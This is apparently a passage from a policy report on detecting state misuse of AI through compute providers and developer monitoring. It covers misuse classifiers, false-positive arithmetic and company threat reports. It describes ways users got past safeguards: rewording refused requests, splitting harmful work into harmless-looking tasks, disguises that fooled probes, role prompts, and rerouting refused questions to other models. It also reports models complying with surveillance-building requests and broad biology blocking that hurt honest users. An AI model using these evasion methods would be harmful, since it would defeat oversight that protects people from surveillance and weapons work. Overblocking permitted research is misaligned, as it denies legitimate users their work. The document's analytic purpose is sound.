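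If the customer splits the work evenly among four providers, each rents out 2,500 chips and correctly calculates a total of 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. None has any reason to report the customer, although together they have supplied 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The providers could see the total only if they shared their figures and knew that their four customers were really one. Heim and colleagues propose a secure exchange to protect confidential details, but they note that competitors that share customer information could violate antitrust law. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider outside audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer. They rate such audits as moderately effective but relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

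Splitting the largest training runs across providers would be harder. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. Heim and colleagues argue that if a government set its threshold just above the compute used to train existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few companies worldwide can supply compute on that scale. The argument is much weaker for smaller jobs, which many more providers can handle.

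### Checking who the customer is

Before the 2024 study, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had proposed that the US government make know-your-customer checks compulsory for providers' largest customers. American cloud companies then had no obligation to check who was renting advanced AI chips from them, and Chinese organisations that could not legally buy the chips could use them over the internet. (The US Commerce Department proposed an identification rule for foreign customers in January 2024.)

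Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the checks would apply to customers whose total operations passed a threshold. Providers could easily calculate a customer's total because they already bill for each hour that each chip is used. The government would revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient. Providers would verify these customers, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched the government's description of a high-risk customer. The government could also order them to refuse service to particular organisations. Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than export controls, since a provider can cut off a cloud account at any time but a seller cannot recall a chip after selling it.

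The scheme would work best on customers who use their real names or whose owners are easy to trace. A front company may have genuine registration papers, a working bank account and a director with a clean record. The check can confirm all of these without revealing who gives the director instructions.

Banks deal with this by investigating high-risk customers more thoroughly, including the people who ultimately own or control them, and sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports. Heim and colleagues think providers could do the same, because so few customers rent compute on the largest scale. Avellar and Grunewald describe specialised software that searches company filings and other public records for links to restricted organisations. They rate such checks as moderately effective at screening buyers in advance, but say the checks can't serve as continuous monitoring. Public records are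 also of limited help when the real owner has deliberately stayed out of them. A seller could compare a customer's stated use for the chips with its known line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low.

Egan and Heim's scheme covers the development of powerful models and deliberately leaves out the running of models, so its checks miss other customers. Extending it would be difficult, according to Ansari, because training customers are typically few, large and committed to long jobs, while requests to run a model arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs.

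### Why the amount of compute does not reveal its purpose

Regulators count the operations used to train a model because models trained with more compute are likely to be more capable. They can learn very little from that count about what people do with the model afterwards.

The interior ministry that analysed phone records in the earlier example, in a country of 50 million people, might now want a language model to read every text message. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is realistic. If each person sends 20 messages a day and each message contains 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the model has to read 50 billion tokens a day. A fairly small model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, and performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. The total is 8 × 10²⁰ operations a day.

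One chip from the earlier example, at 40% utilisation, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The ministry would therefore need 24 chips, which fit in three ordinary AI servers. In 90 days they would perform 7.2 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the number used in the training run. Longer messages or written reports on suspects would require more chips, but even ten times as much work would take only about 240, an order that thousands of ordinary businesses might place.

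Proposals for monitoring compute deliberately exclude customers like this. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users. Ansari found that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice all apply to training, not to running a model. Lowering the thresholds far enough to include 24 chips would subject many hospitals, universities and small companies to checks, and the provider still wouldn't know which of them was reading other people's messages.

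Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who suggested in *Position* that providers inspect logs only after a high-precision warning, also consider automated monitoring for unusual patterns of compute use. This could in principle catch tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit from a great deal of computing, such as searching software for security flaws. But they doubt that such use is unusual enough for a provider to notice, or that it will stay so. They find it more promising to combine signals. For example, if a filter flagged dangerous content just as a customer's compute use jumped, the provider might be justified in inspecting a few logs, unless it had already verified that the customer had a legitimate purpose. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether this kind of monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, whose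 parent company is a large cloud provider, so they have some reason to stress the obstacles, but the arithmetic above supports their doubts.

Accounting is more useful when the misuse requires a large training run. A sanctioned military laboratory that wanted to build its own advanced model on rented chips would need thousands of them for months, so the provider would at least know that it had a very large customer to look into.

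### Encryption and confidential computing

Many providers let customers encrypt their data in storage and while it travels over the network. But the machine normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and somebody who controls the machine could in principle read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by using a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data from the rest of the machine and from the provider's staff. The customer decides what to reveal and to whom. Nvidia's H100 chip has this feature, as do many data-centre processors from Intel and AMD.

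When a customer uses confidential computing, the provider still knows how many chips the customer is renting and for how long, and it can measure power use from outside and the volume of network traffic. But it can't look inside a job that seems suspicious. A provider that receives a court order can search the files in an ordinary account, but if the customer uses confidential computing and keeps the keys, the provider may have nothing readable to hand over.

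Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage because it prevents governments from spying on customers through cloud companies. They mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Such orders might make a European bank or an Asian government hesitate to rent American machines, so the feature helps providers win their business. AI developers also have reason to want it, since a thief who copied a model's weights would get the product of an enormous investment.

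A provider could also prefer not to see what its customers do, because it is harder to blame for failing to stop what it can't know about. US guidance on export controls tries to prevent companies that sell chips from using this excuse. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs in a sale create a duty to ask questions, and that sellers may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. When they wrote, the export rules did not yet regulate access to chips through the cloud.

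Confidential computing could in theory also help monitors. The protected area can produce a signed statement about what happened inside it, so a customer could prove that it ran a certain safety test, or trained a model without certain data, while keeping everything else secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use it to check that the model one of them submitted for testing is the one it deployed, although existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined state from cheating. Heim and colleagues note that these methods still need validation in real commercial use.

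Such proofs also require the customer's cooperation. A provider could make them a condition of service, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that ask for less. Goemans and colleagues also question whether monitoring the content of confidential jobs on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Even if a ministry cooperated, it could prove only which program ran on its 24 chips and that nobody had altered the program, which would not establish that the surveillance was lawful.

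## Measured tests: picking out misuse in conversations with AI models

An AI developer that hosts its own model can read what its customers ask, but no company could hire enough people to read it all. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the filters on Claude models have to process trillions of tokens. Software therefore screens nearly all of the text, and people read a small selection.

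### From a single exchange to an investigation

Developers start with misuse classifiers, automated filters that flag requests or answers likely to be harmful. Anthropic runs several at once, each trained to recognise a particular harm. Some classifiers are language models that read the text. Others are probes, tiny programs that read the numbers the main model computes internally. Probes need very little extra computing because the main model has already done most of it. When a classifier flags something, the developer can add a cautionary instruction, pass the request to a weaker model or stop the answer.

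A classifier of this kind normally judges one conversation at a time. It can recognise a request for ransomware, but it can't check whether a user who wants to break into a network has the owner's permission. Anthropic says, in a description of the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, that much high-risk hacking work is also part of security professionals' everyday work. Legitimate cases differ from misuse in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a user can easily misstate both.

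Developers also monitor accounts. Anthropic tries to block the creation of fraudulent accounts, and it compares signals such as a sudden jump in activity with typical patterns of use. These signals can expose a stolen password even if every request looks ordinary, but they would reveal little about a ministry that used its own account at a steady pace.

Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarisation to find misuse that shows only across many interactions. Software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across an account. This can reveal an automated propaganda campaign whose individual posts look harmless, but the second step misses anything the first summaries leave out. Harm spread over many innocuous requests remains harder to detect than harm requested outright. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield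 and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups and found that all of them were poor at locating the point where such spread-out harm began.

Finally, the most serious cases go to a threat intelligence team, the company investigators who trace and ban organised misusers. Anthropic's investigators compare internal records with outside reports and watch hacker forums and social media. They can connect accounts that no classifier would link. However, they can examine only a few cases, and they can't see a ministry's warrants or prisons.

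### What the published tests measured

For a long time outsiders had almost no figures on how well AI companies' filters detect misuse in conversations. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared publicly available filters, but had no access to the leading companies' in-house systems and found no general public evaluation of them. Three developers have since published detailed tests of their own filters.

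In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The team measured false positives (harmless exchanges wrongly flagged) by running the filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. To measure how well it stopped misuse, testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to weapons questions past it.

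*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports tests of probes meant to detect cyberattacks in users' requests. The harmless examples included coding prompts from real users. Experts wrote some of the attack examples, and AI models generated others.

The newest test comes from the developer Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) covers long sessions in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. About half of the 6,282 test sessions came from real deployment, and the rest were synthetic or came from outside suppliers.

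| Test | Misuse caught | Harmless use flagged | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues | all but one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts | about 0.05% of real queries | 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of filters needed |
| Kramár and colleagues | 91% of short attacks, 74% of attacks over several turns | 0.7% of coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity prompts | under 1/10,000 of the cost of a language model as reviewer |
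| Alfano and colleagues | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless test sessions, 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% less output, with one chip added to four |

The 0.05% figure is the most useful for judging everyday monitoring because it comes from a month of live traffic. It includes any real misuse the filter caught, but that was probably a tiny part. The first version of the filter, a year earlier, flagged 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to computing costs, so Anthropic has since made monitoring for this kind of misuse much cheaper and less annoying to customers.

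The catch rates are less certain. Nobody knows how much misuse real traffic contains, so the teams could only count how many of their own known examples the filters caught. In Reflection AI's test, a language model decided which passages were harmful, and the team left out passages it could not settle, which were probably among the hardest.

Determined attackers also evade detection more often than average ones. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had reworded to disguise them. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten their model's other defences, and their probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Those attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, whereas a state hacking unit would. Disguise does have a drawback for the attacker, as it did for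 hidden training runs. Two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried cut Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

The false positives mainly affect specialists. Google's probe flagged harmless cybersecurity prompts nearly ten times as often as coding prompts. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a general chemistry test and 26% in a graduate-level one. This matters for detecting misuse by states because chemists at a government weapons laboratory ask questions that resemble those of other chemists.

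None of the three tests covered mass surveillance or fraud, where the wording of a request is less likely to give the misuse away.

### How many false alarms a company will accept

A company can make the same filter stricter or more lenient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a trade-off in which catching more misuse means flagging more harmless requests, slowing the service or spending more money. When Kramár and colleagues set the sensitivity of their probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This was statistically sound because attacks are very rare, but a company that wants to keep its customers would also favor fewer false alarms.

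For biology, by contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked and sent to a weaker model, because it feared the new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. This made Fable 5 considerably less useful to honest users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when testers counted refusals as failures, its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56%. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had reduced these diversions by about 85%, though the company still blocked professional research in fields such as virology.

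At least one company has accepted a large commercial cost to prevent a catastrophe that would also have ruined its reputation. This doesn't show that it would do as much to protect dissidents abroad.

Blocking can also tolerate far more errors than investigating can. Anthropic said its Fable 5 safeguards diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Software can divert millions of sessions without anyone reading them, but somebody has to look at the alerts to discover that a particular user works for a foreign intelligence service.

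### Ten conversations in 100 million

The main obstacle to investigating alerts is the low base rate, the share of all conversations that are misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and ten of them belong to a state operation. Its filter catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations.

The filter produces nine true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

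share of alerts that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Here b is one in ten million, and the answer is about one in 11,000. The operation almost certainly sets off an alert every day, but that alert is hard to find among the others. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the company must pay for 8,300 hours of reading a day, or about 1,040 full-time reviewers working seven days a week.

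At the 0.05% false positive rate that Anthropic measured on real traffic, the company would still need about 520 reviewers, and Anthropic's filter covers only one family of weapons. Laboratory tests often allow far higher rates. Pramod and colleagues, who point out that misuse is common in benchmarks but rare in the real world, compared monitors at a false positive rate of up to 10%. A 10% rate would produce ten million alerts a day on this traffic.

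A second filter can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier rereads the flagged conversations, keeping 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves eight true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which ten or eleven people could read. Because this classifier reads only a thousandth of the traffic, it can be expensive to run.

This calculation assumes that a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first filter is no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged by the second. But a security consultant's notes may look suspicious to both. If the second filter passed on 20% of the first filter's false alerts instead of 1%, the company would need about 210 reviewers, so it helps to combine filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less often than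 those of two language-model classifiers, and that the mixed pair performed better. In their month of live traffic, the probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, roughly one in 110 of those passed on. But their probe was set to flag exchanges much more readily than the first filter in this example, so many of the cases it passed on were probably easy to clear.

A company can also judge accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the 100 million daily conversations come from 20 million accounts, each with five a day, and the state operation uses one account for its ten daily conversations. Over 30 days, the first filter flags about 270 of the operation's 300 conversations. An innocent account has 150 conversations in that time and gets an average of 0.15 false flags. If false flags fall at random and the company investigates only accounts with at least five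 flags, it will investigate about ten innocent accounts each month, which one investigator could handle.

In practice, false flags are concentrated among certain users, such as security professionals. Suppose 20,000 of the accounts belong to these professionals and the filter wrongly flags 5% of their conversations, a little below the rate Google measured on harmless cybersecurity prompts. More than 17,000 of those accounts will receive five flags in a month. At half an hour per account, the company needs about 36 reviewers, still a small fraction of 1,040. It can also verify a professional's employer once and then check that account less often. But an intelligence service could pose as a security firm, and verification would then help to hide it. An operation spread across many accounts would also have fewer flags on each, making it harder to detect unless investigators could link the accounts.

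### Who reads the alerts

A large developer could afford a few dozen reviewers, but it is harder to find out how many it employs. Anthropic's description of its safeguards team lists specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence, but gives no headcount. The overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's detection systems but also omits staff numbers. The size of the threat intelligence team matters most, because its members are the ones who would recognise a state operation.

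Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. The company reported 690,000 bans for the next six months, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day. In that last period, banned users made 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans.

These totals show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence about national-scale misuse, because they also include people who merely used the service from an unsupported country. The company doesn't report alongside them how many accounts it reviewed before choosing which to ban. The small number of reversals doesn't prove that nearly all the bans were right, because an innocent user may have switched to a rival instead of appealing.

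AI reviewers have made the shortage of human reviewers much less serious. The median session in Reflection AI's tests was about 19,000 tokens long. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the model could read 100,000 flagged sessions of that length a day for about $20,000. Human reviewers paid $30 an hour would cost $250,000, even at an optimistic five minutes per session. A cheaper model could do much of the work.

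AI reviewers are also good at clearing plainly innocent cases. When Alfano and colleagues gave 3,217 harmless coding sessions to three language models, each model flagged at most three sessions. The models did worse on difficult material. Kimi K3, one of these models, caught 72.7% of harmful passages in the main test, compared with 93.1% for the specialised probe. In Google's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity prompts. Such a reviewer can reduce the number of cases left to check, but many of those remaining will be the kind it judges least reliably.

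Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Confirming a state operation takes much longer than five minutes. If ten of the 1,000 alerts left after the second filter each needed two days of investigation, that would occupy 20 more people every day, and they would need to know the relevant languages and the habits of particular hacking groups. The sceptics' claim about capacity has therefore become weak for reading and sorting, but nobody outside the companies can judge well whether it holds for expert investigation.

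### Conversations the developer does not keep

Summaries and investigations depend on stored conversations. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking, want the developer to keep no content (zero data retention). A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the developer can't summarise last month's conversations or reread them after a tip from the police. For past activity, its investigators have only names, bills and volumes of use, which is not much more than a compute provider has.

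Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough. With Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping all conversations for 30 days. According to its help pages, customers eligible for zero retention could continue to use earlier models on their existing terms, which left a gap for anyone who could manage with an older model.

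Many customers found the new rule hard to accept, and within three months Anthropic announced a compromise it had designed with more than 100 of them. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data for serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

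This arrangement makes sense for a bank that fears a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password. The bank wants to catch the misuser, and its staff can lawfully read documents that Anthropic's staff cannot. It works badly if the customer is the misuser, because the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic says the arrangement requires no human review by its own employees, and doesn't specify in its announcement when they could step in. It lists offensive cyber work, biological weapons capabilities and stolen credentials as examples of misuse, but not surveillance, although the customers consulted included some in the public sector.

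## Company threat reports: what AI developers have caught and missed

Several AI developers publish threat reports describing groups they have banned and what those groups were doing. The fullest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include espionage, propaganda, surveillance, weapons work, fraud and the copying of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and acknowledges that they aren't typical. They are good evidence of what a developer can find out about its users, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

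### One subscriber and 25 million SIM cards in Mali

The case closest to the earlier interior ministry example comes from Mali. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Anthropic's model Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on its owner.

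In Mali, Anthropic learned that the system would bypass judicial approval because the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers. Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain records, and Anthropic concluded that the consultant had designed the system to get around that rule. Someone who has Claude build such a system must tell it which safeguards to leave out, whereas the imaginary ministry could hide whether a judge had approved a search, since someone using a finished system may never mention the law.

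Anthropic could see much less once the software was in use, because the intelligence service runs it on its own premises with models that Anthropic does not host. Anthropic could not see whose numbers officers entered or what happened to those people. It cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, but does not connect any particular arrest to the system. It also does not say how long the consultant had been working. The ban stopped further design work but, as Anthropic acknowledges, did not affect the system already in use.

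Catching the consultant earlier might have made a difference, because a banned customer keeps any software already written with the model, whereas a banned propagandist has to find another source of text. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a commercial surveillance company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. That project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

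### Two security units in Iran

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran. It has high confidence that both worked with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had seven departments, as well as offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. That is about 17 people a day, far too little work to stand out in a cloud provider's records. The unit also had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

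The second unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. Its main product was a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool that collected the identities of social media users. The two units shared no code or staff, but both built tools for the same central case system, called Arman. A person's file in Arman held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". By comparing the units' Claude accounts, Anthropic's investigators could see that both were feeding one national system.

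They did not see what officers did under the "action" tab. The figure of 6,388 comes from the unit itself, and an office that reports to senior officials has reason to exaggerate its output. Anthropic doesn't say how long either unit had been using Claude or what the units did after the ban. The browser extension was already in use by then, and Arman belongs to the state.

Claude refused the units' open requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests to build surveillance software. Code that displays a person's file looks much the same whether the person is a hospital patient or a dissident. Anthropic noticed a similar weakness with another Iranian user, who was writing malware against people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into smaller tasks that each looked harmless. Pramod and colleagues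 found the same weakness in their tests of monitoring systems.

### Daily reports for the police in China

The Chinese case covers three operations linked to city police and state security offices. A cyber police unit used Claude to track online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send its supervisors daily reports on sensitive incidents. A state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so colleagues could do the same. A police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which can mean stopping them on their way to lodge a complaint, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements.

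The bureau also asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic therefore had early signs that a foreign security service was interested in particular gatherings, which the Canadian and Turkish authorities would probably have wanted to know. Anthropic says it shares such findings with authorities where appropriate, but doesn't say whether it did so here.

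Anthropic's safeguards did badly. Claude refused the student's first request but provided the ten names after the student reworded it. In another of the three operations, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions there were or how many months they spanned.

Lack of information can hardly explain this failure. The bureau's manual included a prompt that told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving China's national security apparatus, which is a very clear sign of misuse. A user in a related operation, which compiled files on religious leaders across Asia, mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic had the text on its computers, and either no filter was set up to detect this kind of misuse or nobody had followed up the alerts. The first explanation would fit the published tests of misuse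 filters, which covered weapons and hacking but not surveillance.

After the bans, Anthropic began mapping the users' wider networks, which was easier because two of the three operations used the same commercial relay. The police still have their database, and the bureau still has its manual, which would presumably work with another company's model. Anthropic could not see what happened to the ten citizens.

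### Weapons programmes

Anthropic says that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons work by piecing it together from recovered hardware and public sources. Its report describes six cases the company found by looking at how people used Claude: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group, in northern Yemen, was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, one with a target range of over 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. It then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

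A panel that examines wreckage learns about a weapon after somebody has used it. Anthropic's records, by contrast, contained a weapons programme's aims, its unfinished software and a failed test, although the company doesn't state how soon an investigator read them. Records from a Chinese case also showed intentions, which satellite images can't capture. A military researcher was building software to decide which enemy air defences to attack first, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

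These cases are the strongest evidence that companies have the information to recognise misuse by states. Anthropic goes further, arguing that AI companies will keep gaining insight that even governments lack. It can't be sure of this, because intelligence agencies don't publish what they intercept. But it did have information that United Nations panels and journalists normally get much later or not at all.

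Anthropic's information was also incomplete. The company acknowledges that it could see only part of the Yemeni programme. In one Russian case, freelance developers of a drone swarm claimed to have defence ministry funding, which Anthropic could not verify. A Chinese user who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system claimed to be an American defence manufacturer. Anthropic didn't believe this but could not identify the real organisation. An intelligence agency could compare such claims with intercepted messages or bank records.

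Weapons procurement is harder to detect than weapons development. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, and Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane. The purpose became clear in briefings to the director, where the manager openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A seller receiving one of the emails would have seen only an inquiry from an unnamed research organisation.

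Misuse is even harder to identify in biology, because the same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five cases of risky research by working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. So most of what a company reads may be harmless, even when it already has reason to suspect the users.

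### What users did after a ban

One of the biology cases is also the best record of what can happen after a ban. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily, which led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform reached Claude through a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which no content was kept. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The platform's scientists also continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, and its developer modified the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model.

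In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some other users moved to open-weight models once the company's safeguards or bans became too much trouble. Some don't need to switch. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario was already running a separate model on an internal network, and the Yemeni group had built simulation software that worked without Claude. Neither Klein nor Anthropic's report gives the share of banned users who continue elsewhere, so the invented 60% in the earlier calculation still can't be replaced with a measured figure.

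Bans and filters sometimes push people towards weaker tools. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu could use only Anthropic's least capable models, because the newer ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. This is much less reassuring for surveillance, since none of the surveillance cases involved the company's most powerful models.

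Identity checks can miss misusers who steal someone else's access. A French-speaking activist hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month, accessing a model only through stolen keys (the passwords that let software use it). The activity appeared under the names of the keys' real owners, who would have passed any identity check. In Bangladesh, one person ran a fake-news operation by rotating through 29 accounts.

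### How much each company can see

Anthropic had caught a large state operation before. In mid-September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 targets, and two months later it published an account, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Stopping the spread of the group's method has been harder. By September 2026 Anthropic had found that every kind of attacker it investigated, even lone individuals, was letting AI agents carry out much of an attack.

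In another analysis, Anthropic covered many more users in less depth. It examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. The sample is useful because it includes ordinary criminals as well as the striking cases. But it includes only people Anthropic caught, and hackers who are good at hiding may behave differently. Anthropic also banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, so it has publicly analysed only a tiny fraction of the accounts it bans.

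Google's evidence comes partly from outside its own AI service. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on its model Gemini, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google unit that helps organisations after a break-in. In November Google described what its analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that the system used both leading models and models on the attackers' own machines. Investigators found Russian comments in the code and victims' data on a server that the attackers used to prepare their operations, but they did not name a group or a state.

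A developer that relied only on its own logs would have missed whatever ran on the attackers' machines. Google could learn about some of that activity because it also has a security business, Mandiant, and few AI developers have anything similar.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation. The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI didn't see the group using ChatGPT to make its propaganda. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI learned from these reports what the group was trying to do and what it claimed to have achieved, though the operators may have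 exaggerated to their superior.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A filter that looked only for AI-written propaganda would therefore have found little. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a scale of how far propaganda spreads, its highest rating so far for an operation it had disrupted. Yet it came across the operation mainly through the operators' office paperwork.

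Some misusers divide their work among several AI companies. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI warned that groups may use different models at different points in an operation. A Chinese app studio did this to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks, while other companies' models produced pictures and suggested replies for paid human helpers. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

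The companies do exchange some information. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban led Anthropic to an operation that mass-produced political posts in Kenya. Anthropic also told the other AI companies involved about the dating apps.

### When the company itself is the victim

Gatekeeper theory predicts that a company will monitor most eagerly when it bears the harm itself. AI developers bear the harm when a rival copies their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, often through fake accounts, and has published counts for five of them.

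| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

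The daily averages assume that the first two campaigns lasted for all of May, June and July.

Anthropic has put a lot of engineering into stopping others from copying its models. It has built classifiers to detect copying, and it made Claude summarise its reasoning so that stolen conversations are less useful for training. Its investigators try to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It has also launched new classifiers against weapons work. It describes its response to the Chinese surveillance cases in less detail. It says it improved its detections, began tracking the users' digital signatures, and is using its findings in new safeguards and in training its models.

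The difference in how Anthropic reports copying and surveillance doesn't necessarily mean that it cares more about its business than about dissidents. Copying is much easier to measure. Alibaba's campaign averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day, whereas one of the Chinese surveillance operations processed about 15 to 30 news articles. Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety problem, because the copy gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. And its report gives more space to surveillance than to copying, although the consultant in Mali posed very little financial risk to Anthropic.

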